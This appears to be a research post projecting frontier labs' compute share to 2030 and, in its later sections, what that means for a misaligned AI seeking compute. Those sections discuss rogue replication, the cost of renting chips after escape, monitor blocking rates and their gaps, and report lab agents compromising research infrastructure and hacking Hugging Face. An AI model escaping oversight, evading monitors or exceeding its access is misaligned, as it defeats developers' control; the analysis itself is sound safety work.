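| End of year | OpenAI (million H100e) | World (million H100e) | Share | Ratio to rest of world |
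|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 5.3 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 2025 | 1.74 | 16 | 11% | 0.12 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 5.5–7 | 43 | 13–16% | 0.15–0.20 |

The 2023 row is too uncertain to be of much use. It assumes that the world's stock grew threefold in 2025, but OpenAI's share at the end of 2023 would be 5% if the stock grew 2.8-fold and 11% if it grew 3.2-fold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also starts its counts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else, so the early world totals leave out some chips.

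The ratio in the 2024 row depends on how one estimates OpenAI's fleet. The spending method gives a fleet of 506,000 H100e and a ratio of 0.10, which implies a gradual climb. Under the power method, the ratio was flat in 2024 and then rose by half in 2025. Both methods show a rise in 2025. If chips take six months to go into service, so that only 12 million were running, the ratio was already 0.17 at the end of 2025.

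OpenAI's ratio is likely to rise in 2026, but the size of the rise is less certain. If the world has 35 million H100e, the middle of the earlier range, the ratio is 0.19 to 0.25. Even the least favourable combination, 5.5 million for OpenAI and 48 million for the world, gives 0.13, slightly above the 2025 figure.

Anthropic's ratio doubled in 2025, from 0.04 to 0.08. If its fleet ends 2026 at 3 million to 4 million H100e, the ratio will be between 0.08 and 0.10. In that case, Anthropic will have done little more than keep pace with the world despite enormous spending, partly because it is paying high prices for short-term compute.

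H100e probably understates the advantage of having the newest chips. Epoch AI found that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year by the usual eight-bit measure, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because recent chips improved more at running agents than in peak speed. If the labs get a larger share of the new chips than they have of the old ones, their lead in running agents is growing faster than the table shows.

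### Projecting the ratio to 2030

A projection needs a starting share and two growth rates:

share after *t* years = starting share × (lab's yearly growth ÷ market's yearly growth)^*t*

ratio = share ÷ (1 − share)

OpenAI starts with 10.9% of the world's compute. If its fleet grows fourfold a year and the world's stock threefold, its share rises by a third every year, reaching 19% after two years (10.9% × (4/3)²) and 46% after five. The ratio of its compute to the rest of the world's would be 0.24 after two years and 0.85 after five.

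The table repeats this for the two narrower measures of the market and for two other cases, in which the lab grows threefold or only 2.5-fold a year. Each market grows threefold a year. The rented pool starts at 7 million H100e, near the middle of the earlier estimate, and the ratio excludes OpenAI's own contracts. The uncommitted pool starts at 0.15 million, which is a guess.

| Market | Lab's yearly growth | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
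|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of world | 4-fold | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Rest of world | 3-fold | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Rest of world | 2.5-fold | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Rented pool | 4-fold | 0.33 | 0.79 | impossible |
| Rented pool | 3-fold | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rented pool | 2.5-fold | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Uncommitted pool | 4-fold | 12 | 21 | 49 |
| Uncommitted pool | 3-fold | 12 | 12 | 12 |
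| Uncommitted pool | 2.5-fold | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The ratios between the lab and the market depend only on their relative growth, so they stay the same if both slow by the same proportion. They can therefore hold even though the absolute numbers in the fast case are implausible. Those numbers would give OpenAI 1.8 billion H100e in 2030, which would need about 600 GW even with the chips planned for Stargate New Mexico.

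The fast case requires more compute than OpenAI plans to buy, even with a lower estimate of the world's total. If the world has 400 million H100e in 2030, as the capital-spending projection suggests, a ratio of 0.85 means a fleet of about 183 million H100e, or 63 GW. That is more than twice the capacity implied by OpenAI's most ambitious budget. The next table converts all three of OpenAI's 2026 budgets, using the same world total and 2.9 million H100e per gigawatt for OpenAI.

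| OpenAI's plan | Implied capacity, end of 2030 | Fleet (million H100e) | Share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, $600 billion | 15 GW | 44 | 11% | 0.12 |
| December, $750 billion | 23 GW | 67 | 17% | 0.20 |
| July, $856 billion | 29 GW | 84 | 21% | 0.27 |

The February plan would return OpenAI to its ratio at the end of 2025. The December plan would leave it roughly where it is now, so the gap would have widened until 2026 and then stayed about the same. These figures depend heavily on the world total. Under the December plan, the ratio is 0.41 if the total is 230 million, the low end of the earlier range, and 0.12 if it is 610 million, the high end.

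Another figure points towards the slower end. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that OpenAI projected $121 billion of compute spending by 2028. If that covers 2028 alone, it fits the February plan's figure of about $115 billion for that year.

The rented pool reaches its limit sooner because the labs already rent so much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had 29% to 65% of it at the end of 2025. If the compute they rent grew fourfold a year and the pool grew threefold, they would be renting every chip in it sometime between mid-2027 and spring 2030. That can't happen while anyone else has a contract, so either the labs' growth slows or cloud companies rent out chips they now keep for themselves, as SpaceX has already done at Memphis.

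Contracts for future years also suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the rented pool will not fall soon. Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, relayed a report in the spring of 2026 that the two labs accounted for more than half of the revenue that cloud companies expect from signed contracts. These backlogs are measured in dollars and run for many years, so the figure is not the labs' share of today's chips. The estimates for 2026 are too rough to show whether the gap is widening or narrowing, because the range for OpenAI's ratio to the rest of the pool was 0.2 to 0.6 a year ago and is 0.2 to 2.3 now.

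The uncommitted pool is different because its size depends mostly on how many chips happen to be unsold. OpenAI's fleet was 3.5 to 35 times the size of that pool at the end of 2025 and is now 18 to 700 times its size. The ranges overlap, but the fleet more than tripled in a year when on-demand chips sold out, so the ratio must have risen. It could fall just as quickly if Anthropic and Google gave up their SpaceX leases and nobody else took the chips. About 1.4 million H100e would then become available, and a fleet of OpenAI's present size would be about four times the size of the pool. No scenario in the first table changes the ratio that much in a few months.

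### When the labs run out of headroom

The fast case can't hold for every lab at once. The five frontier labs together had about 38% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If each lab's share grew by a third every year, the five would have 100% by the spring of 2029. If only 12 million H100e were running worldwide in 2025, their combined share was already 51% and would reach 100% a year earlier.

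The five labs' combined share is limited to less than 100%. Google's advertising and search, Meta's recommendations and Chinese companies used roughly 2.5 million of the 16 million H100e, and these companies have little reason to give up that compute. If these uses keep the same share of the total, the five labs can have at most about 84%, which they would reach in the autumn of 2028. OpenAI's share would then be 24% and its ratio 0.31. To reach the 46% of the fast case, OpenAI would have to take compute from the other four labs as well as from everyone else.

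Josh You made a version of this argument for Epoch AI in May 2026, about OpenAI and Anthropic alone. He uses "headroom" for the compute that the leading labs don't yet use. While there is headroom, a lab with enough money can grow faster than the chip industry by buying a larger share of its output, without anyone building more factories. In his illustration, the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

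Once the headroom is gone, a lab's compute can grow only as fast as the world's. You estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. His own figure of 30% more computing per dollar each year implies that spending would have to roughly triple. Starting from the $1 trillion he assumes for 2027, spending would be about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029. He puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's economic output, so spending would reach about 9% in two years. He thinks this is possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

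He expects the frontier labs' compute to grow more slowly, the labs to dominate the industry, or both. He doesn't expect progress to stop. Even if spending on chips stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for some years, the chips would keep improving, and companies could still train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

The gap would stop widening when the headroom ran out, but this would not be good news for an outsider, because it would mean the labs already had nearly all the compute they could get.

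The two growth rates are the weak point. You himself says the data don't support a stable trend for either side, and the rates have changed since May. World compute is now growing closer to 2.6-fold than threefold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. OpenAI forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, which You reads as perhaps 12 GW. That would be slower growth than OpenAI had from 2023 to 2025.

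Anthropic's planned growth slows more clearly. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its capacity was 1.4 GW in 2025 and is planned to reach 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Those are increases of 3.6-fold, 1.9-fold and about 1.6-fold. Better chips add to the growth in compute, but the rest of the world gets better chips too.

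You also acknowledges that the headroom is not readily available. Long contracts cover much of it, so a lab has to wait for them to end or buy out the current user, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

### Patel's forecast for 2028

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the labs to use up the headroom quickly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 and would take 40 to 50% of it in 2027. If the trend continued, he said, they would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

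Patel's argument rests on what each buyer can earn from a megawatt. Long-term compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. Anyone can cover that by downloading an open-weight model and selling access to it, so the price has a floor. But Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it can outbid almost everyone for the next megawatt and still make a profit. Its rivals earn more by renting chips to it than by using them. Patel sees SpaceX's leases as the first example.

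Patel has a commercial interest in this market. His firm sells market data, and *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis on the $200B AI CapEx* (Latent.Space, 2026) describes him as an adviser to top labs, hyperscalers, hedge funds and chip companies. But he also has better access to contracts than most outsiders, so the forecast is worth checking against its own numbers.

He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's figures suggest that about 20 GW was in place at the end of 2025, after doubling the chips' power to allow for the equipment around them. If the two labs take 30% of the additions in 2026, 45% in 2027 and 60% in 2028, they would have about 77 GW of the 170 GW total, or 45%, by the end of 2028.

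Newer chips do more computing per watt, and the labs' fleets would be newer than average. Assuming 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt for chips added in 2026, 2 million in 2027 and 2.9 million in 2028, the labs would have 51% of total compute. The forecast is therefore barely consistent with itself, and only if the labs' share of new compute keeps rising. If that share stays at 45% in 2028, they would have 42% of the total.

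Dylan Patel's host, Dwarkesh Patel, extended the trend to 100 GW for the two labs by the end of 2028. Dylan Patel called that "very aggressive". By his figures, the labs would have about 35 GW at the end of 2027, so to reach 100 GW they would need 65 of the 70 GW that the world adds in 2028.

The labs' reported plans fit Patel's forecast less well. If Anthropic goes from 5 to 9.5 GW in 2027 and OpenAI from about 5.5 to 12 GW, together they add 11 GW, or 22% of the 50 GW that Patel expects the world to add. If OpenAI instead follows its December budget at a steady pace, it adds only about 2.4 GW, and the two labs' share falls to 14%. Patel also counts the compute that cloud companies use to sell the labs' models, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

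His percentage could still be right if both numbers are lower. Under the capital-spending projection, the world adds about 35 million H100e in 2027, or roughly 17 GW at 2 million per gigawatt. The labs' plans would be 40 to 65% of that. Whether the labs take a fifth or a half of new compute next year therefore depends more on how much the world builds than on how much the labs buy, and estimates of the world total differ by a factor of three.

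The forecast for 2026 may also overstate Anthropic's capacity. Patel predicted that both labs would be above 5 GW by December, but in March, on an earlier episode of Dwarkesh Podcast, he had said it would be "really tough" for Anthropic to get well above that figure. People with knowledge of its plans later gave a figure of a little over 3.5 GW.

Patel gave reasons the trend might not continue. To take most of the new compute in 2028, the labs would have to pay perhaps $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and he wasn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell that much at any price. Most operators find a customer before they build because lenders require it, so only a few companies with strong balance sheets can wait for the highest bidder. He expected most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

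He worried most about governments and the labs' own caution. A lab that can't release its best model earns less from each megawatt and loses its advantage in the bidding, while open-weight competitors carry on. In August he cited OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra. That delay was short, since Astra was leading Epoch AI's capabilities index by mid-September.

### What would narrow the gap

A shortage of money is the most obvious threat to the labs' growth. SemiAnalysis projects that the industry will spend about $11 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029 and would need to borrow $5 trillion of it. According to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*, the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic just below investment grade, which would make its debt more expensive. As early as April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited reports that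 investors were less willing to buy OpenAI's shares because of its spending on compute.

Supplier guarantees have covered this weakness so far, but they have limits. According to UA.News, an analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease again after a default than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School added that the guarantees protect individual lenders but may concentrate risk in the financial system as a whole.

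Tight credit would narrow the gap only if it hurt the labs more than their competitors for chips. Neoclouds now pay more to borrow than the labs' financing vehicles do, so tight credit could shrink the open market first. Evidence of narrowing would be another cut in OpenAI's compute budget, to $600 billion or below, in a year when CoreWeave and its peers still bring their planned power into service. If both sides cut, the ratio would stay about the same.

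Late construction is more likely than a failure of funding, since all five gigawatt campuses that Epoch AI forecast for 2026 ran behind schedule. A fleet that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so if OpenAI's sites run six months late, its fleet at any given date is half the planned size. In the fast case, its share at the end of 2027 would be 10% instead of 19%. If everyone else is also six months late, the share falls only to 17%. The effect of delays therefore depends mainly on whether the labs' campuses slip further than everyone else's. They may well, because a lab depends on a few enormous sites, while a neocloud can spread its chips over many small ones.

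Satellite images and permits will show fairly early whether the Shackelford County and New Mexico sites are delayed. If neither has chips running in early 2029 while the other sites in Epoch AI's database are on schedule, those delays will be the reason the labs' share has fallen short.

When a lab's campus is delayed, small buyers can find it harder to get compute until it opens. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had to turn to short-term compute when demand outran its bookings. A lab whose campus is late will probably do the same. Its compute would be smaller than planned relative to the rest of the world's, but would grow relative to the uncommitted pool as it bought up whatever was free.

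Falling demand would show up in the opposite order. The labs' revenue growth has already slowed. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion by August, but had stopped rising by the end of November, at about $50 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, which is still very fast, and part of the slowdown may come from a lack of compute to sell.

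Because the labs' largest contracts are take-or-pay, weaker demand would not shrink their fleets for some time. They would use the spare chips for research or sublet them. The first sign of weaker demand would be Anthropic or Google giving notice to SpaceX in early 2027 with no other lab taking over the capacity. Rents would also fall for large clusters as well as small ones. According to Musk, this had not happened by late November. If the labs only moved the spare chips to research, the gap would stay the same.

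Supply could also catch up while demand keeps growing. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the second. Because the chips were also more powerful, their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July, so supply will probably jump again. Axios noted that some of the hyperscalers' spending in 2026 went towards data-centre leases and power contracts for later years.

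More chips help outsiders only if outsiders get them. TPUs go mainly to Google and to customers such as Anthropic, so most of that jump may widen the gap. Nvidia has an interest in spreading its chips more widely, since two or three giant buyers would have a great deal of power over its prices. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is funding neoclouds to bring about a "multipolar world". In August, The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long* pointed to some movement in that direction among neoclouds, though not at Amazon.

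Rents and the labs' revenue together would show whether supply has caught up or demand has fallen. If one-year rents drop for two or three quarters and a start-up can again find 64 chips with a few phone calls, while the labs' revenue is still rising quickly, then supply has caught up. If rents drop and the labs' revenue stalls, demand has weakened. Falling rents for older chips would not be enough evidence, because they should fall by about a quarter a year even in a balanced market. The labs' share of new contracts would also have to shrink to show that the gap itself is closing. CoreWeave's backlog is the best public source for tracking that share, since OpenAI and Meta made up as much as 55% of it at the end of 2025.

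## What does the gap mean for an AI system that seeks compute?

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might want more compute to run more copies of itself or to train a successor. Its two main options would be to use the compute a lab gives it for research, or to leave the lab and rent chips with money it had earned or stolen. The compute inside labs probably matters more than it used to, mainly because labs now hand much more work to AI agents. The fact that OpenAI's fleet has grown faster than the market explains less of the change.

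METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the outside route in 2024, calling it "rogue replication". In this threat model, a system escapes its developer's control, obtains money, rents chips and runs more copies of itself. Such a system could survive without becoming large. Sellers could shut it out of most of the chip supply and would probably get better at this.

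On the inside route, a system doesn't need to obtain compute, because the lab has already given it chips. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists misaligned internal agents and rogue employees among the dangers of automating AI research. It also warns that dangerous abilities could spread if someone stole a model or a model copied itself out of the lab, so the inside route can lead to the outside one.

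Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates how much compute AI systems could use inside a leading AI company. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and uses OpenAI as its example. Dean expected the company's share of the world's compute to rise from about 5% in 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. As AI systems took over the research, experiments would grow from 4% of the company's compute to 35%, and running the AI researchers would grow from 1% to 6%. By the last quarter of 2027, experiments would use about 5 million H100e, and about 1 million more would run some 600,000 copies of the AI researchers.

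His totals have held up well so far. He forecast 40 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2026 and an average of 4 million for the leading company during the year. Current estimates are 35 million to 43 million for the world and about 3.8 million for OpenAI. His division of the company's compute is much less certain. He called it a best guess, and it depends on the scenario's rapid progress.

### What a thousandth of a fleet costs outside

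OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a thousandth of its fleet was 1,740. At $2.35 an hour, the typical price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026, an outsider would pay:

1,740 H100e × 8,760 hours × $2.35 ≈ $36 million a year

The chips might be harder to find than the money, since this is 27 times the 64 H100s that SemiAnalysis struggled to find early in the year. SpaceX could probably supply enough, but they would cost $61 million to $76 million at its late-November prices of $4 to $5 per H100e-hour.

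Running 1,740 H100e for a year provides almost enough compute to train a model of GPT-4's size. Dean assumes that training achieves about 30% of an H100's peak speed of 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations over the year. By his figures, that is four-fifths of the compute used to train GPT-4, but less than a thousandth of that for the largest training run he expected by early 2027.

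### What agents inside labs already use

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures on this.

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which write and run code over many steps. OpenAI values this use at the list prices that outside developers pay for its models. The August figures below come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), and the later ones come from or are based on the sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

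| Date (2026) | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | about $1,500 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Epoch AI found in early October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. The median grew at about that rate over the two months as a whole, but it rose only 62% from September to October, while the 90th percentile rose 105%. Monthly doubling can't last long, because another year of it would put the median at nearly $10 million per researcher per day.

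So far, researchers' agents use little compute compared with OpenAI's whole fleet. In the October figures, 100 of every 1,000 researchers use at least $23,000 a day each and another 400 use at least $2,400 each, which adds up to at least $3.3 million a day at list prices. OpenAI planned to spend about $137 million a day on compute in 2026, so the agents of 1,000 researchers would account for at least 2.4% of that. Their share of the actual compute is lower if the list prices include a profit. Dean had assumed 4% for 2026.

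Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a later figure of 5.7, or about two agents running around the clock for each researcher. It also reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

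None of these measures covers the chips that run the experiments an agent starts, which may be the larger amount. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run and 79% of tasks that involved monitoring one. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale a system up. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

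Anthropic published different measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. The 26% is a share of work, which may differ a lot from the share of compute. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems help evaluate the AI's work.

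If Anthropic used 4% of its fleet (Dean's figure) to run its agents, the agents would have had 80,000 to 112,000 H100e in the third quarter, or about three or four each based on Anthropic's agent count. At that rate, the 1,740 H100e that cost $36 million outside the company would run roughly 500 to 650 agents, about a fiftieth of the number already working inside Anthropic.

### Does a wider gap favour the inside route?

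The compute available to an AI system depends on different things in each case:

inside compute = lab's fleet × share of it that agents direct

outside compute = money ÷ rent per H100e, up to the amount that sellers have free

Neither formula includes the lab-to-market ratio. It matters indirectly, when labs buy so much compute that rents rise or sellers run out. Both happened in 2026. A buyer with $36 million could have rented about 2,400 H100s for a year at October 2025 prices, but only about 1,700 at April 2026 prices.

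The share of the labs' compute that agents direct changed much faster than the ratio of the labs' compute to the rest of the world's. OpenAI's ratio probably rose by between a quarter and two-thirds in 2026, while its agents' running time per researcher rose more than fivefold between May and the autumn. Agents' use of compute is therefore a better guide than the ratio to how fast the inside route is growing.

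The inside route's advantage can also grow while the ratio stays the same. The table shows the cost of renting a thousandth of OpenAI's fleet at different dates. The 2030 rows are based on OpenAI's February and December spending plans and the assumption that rents fall 23% a year from their 2026 level.

| Date | OpenAI's fleet (million H100e) | Ratio to rest of world | A thousandth of the fleet (H100e) | Rent per H100e-hour | Cost for a year |
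|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.74 | 0.12 | 1,740 | $2.35 | $36 million |
| End of 2026 | 5.5–7 | 0.15–0.20 | 5,500–7,000 | $2.35 | $113–144 million |
| End of 2030, $600 billion plan | 44 | 0.12 | 44,000 | $0.83 | about $320 million |
| End of 2030, $750 billion plan | 67 | 0.20 | 67,000 | $0.83 | about $485 million |

Under the $600 billion plan, OpenAI has the same ratio in 2030 as in 2025, but renting a thousandth of its fleet costs about nine times as much, because the fleet grows 25-fold while rents fall by only two-thirds. An outsider with $36 million could rent about 5,000 H100e in 2030, nearly three times as many as now, but would be much further behind the lab. A more capable system might earn more, but its income would have to grow by about 55% a year to keep renting a thousandth of the fleet.

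A widening ratio favours the inside route if nothing else changes. But the inside route would also gain if the ratio stayed flat, and it could become less favourable even as the ratio widened if labs let their agents direct less compute.

### Does the amount matter more than the ratio?

If a fixed amount of compute is enough to do serious harm, the size of the labs' lead makes little difference. An escaped system needs at least enough chips to run one copy of itself. Dean expected the largest models of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored at four bits each, they take up 5 terabytes of memory. At his figure of 90 gigabytes per H100, that would require about 56 chips, which would rent for about $1.2 million a year at the March price. No plausible change in the lab-to-market ratio would make that many chips unobtainable, although 56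 is close to the number SemiAnalysis had trouble finding.

Better algorithms lower this threshold. Dean expected the best model to have only about 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027. It would fit on 12 H100s, which together rent for about $250,000 a year. Better algorithms also let the lab run more copies on the same fleet, so the gap doesn't close. But if a certain number of copies is dangerous, each year more buyers can afford to run that many.

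Open-weight models also make harm less dependent on the labs' lead. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber abilities. If an attack needs only a modest number of chips, people with rented compute will therefore be able to carry it out about half a year after a lab's model can, even if no AI system ever escapes.

In Dean's forecast, the share of the world's compute that goes to users outside the big labs, Google, Meta and China falls from 41% at the end of 2024 to 22% three years later, but their total rises about sixfold, from 3.5 million to 22 million H100e. A system that stole compute, or that could wait for contracts to expire, would have more compute available to it every year.

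The uncommitted pool probably shrank in 2026, so a system would have found it harder to get chips within weeks. The pool may grow again by 2030. If it stays at its present fraction of the world's stock, and the stock reaches 400 million H100e that year, between 110,000 and 3.4 million H100e would be uncommitted.

The ratio matters most when the outcome depends on who has more compute. An escaped system trying to build a better successor with 1,740 H100e would be competing with a lab that has more than 3,000 times as much. If it attacked computer networks, it might face defenders using that lab's models. A wider gap makes an escaped system less dangerous in these cases, provided the labs' own systems do what their developers want.

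The agents inside a lab are mostly copies of a few models, so a misaligned goal in one of them would probably be present in thousands of others. The misaligned systems would then have the lab's compute advantage, to the extent they could use it, and a wider gap would make them more dangerous. Absolute amounts of compute seem the better guide to whether an escaped system could survive and cause harm, while the ratio between the lab's compute and the open market's is more relevant to whether anyone outside the lab could stop a system that had taken over compute inside it.

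### Can the lab see and stop it?

A lab's strongest protection is that it owns or controls the compute its agents use. The lab already knows its agents are AI systems, while a cloud company has to find out that a customer is one before it can cut that customer off. Anthropic said an automated monitor checks every action of its research and engineering agents before the action takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

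Labs can stop their agents as well as monitor them, as OpenAI has shown. On 20 July, it shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with more restrictions. Its agents had also hacked the start-up Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

These controls would have to be very effective to offset the difference in scale. If OpenAI used Dean's 4% of its fleet to run research agents at the end of 2026, the agents would have 220,000 to 280,000 H100e, at least 125 times what $36 million would rent outside the lab. If danger rises in proportion to compute, each H100e inside the lab would have to be at least 125 times safer than one outside for the two risks to be equal. That may be true while people direct most of the work and agents struggle with long tasks.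 That assumption becomes harder to rely on as agents work for longer with less supervision, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

Anthropic has a second monitoring system that examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today put the flagged share at one or two transcripts in 1,000, which implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review one in a million or fewer. The low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents nearly always behave well, but it would also be low if the monitor missed misbehavior.

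OpenAI's July shutdown came after its agents had compromised the infrastructure. On 7 August, OpenAI also limited work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Moving the compute reduced the risk only to the extent that the other models were safer.

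A lab that stopped all its agents for three months would also lose a lot of research while its competitors carried on, so it would have a strong reason to restart them early. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for that long, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.
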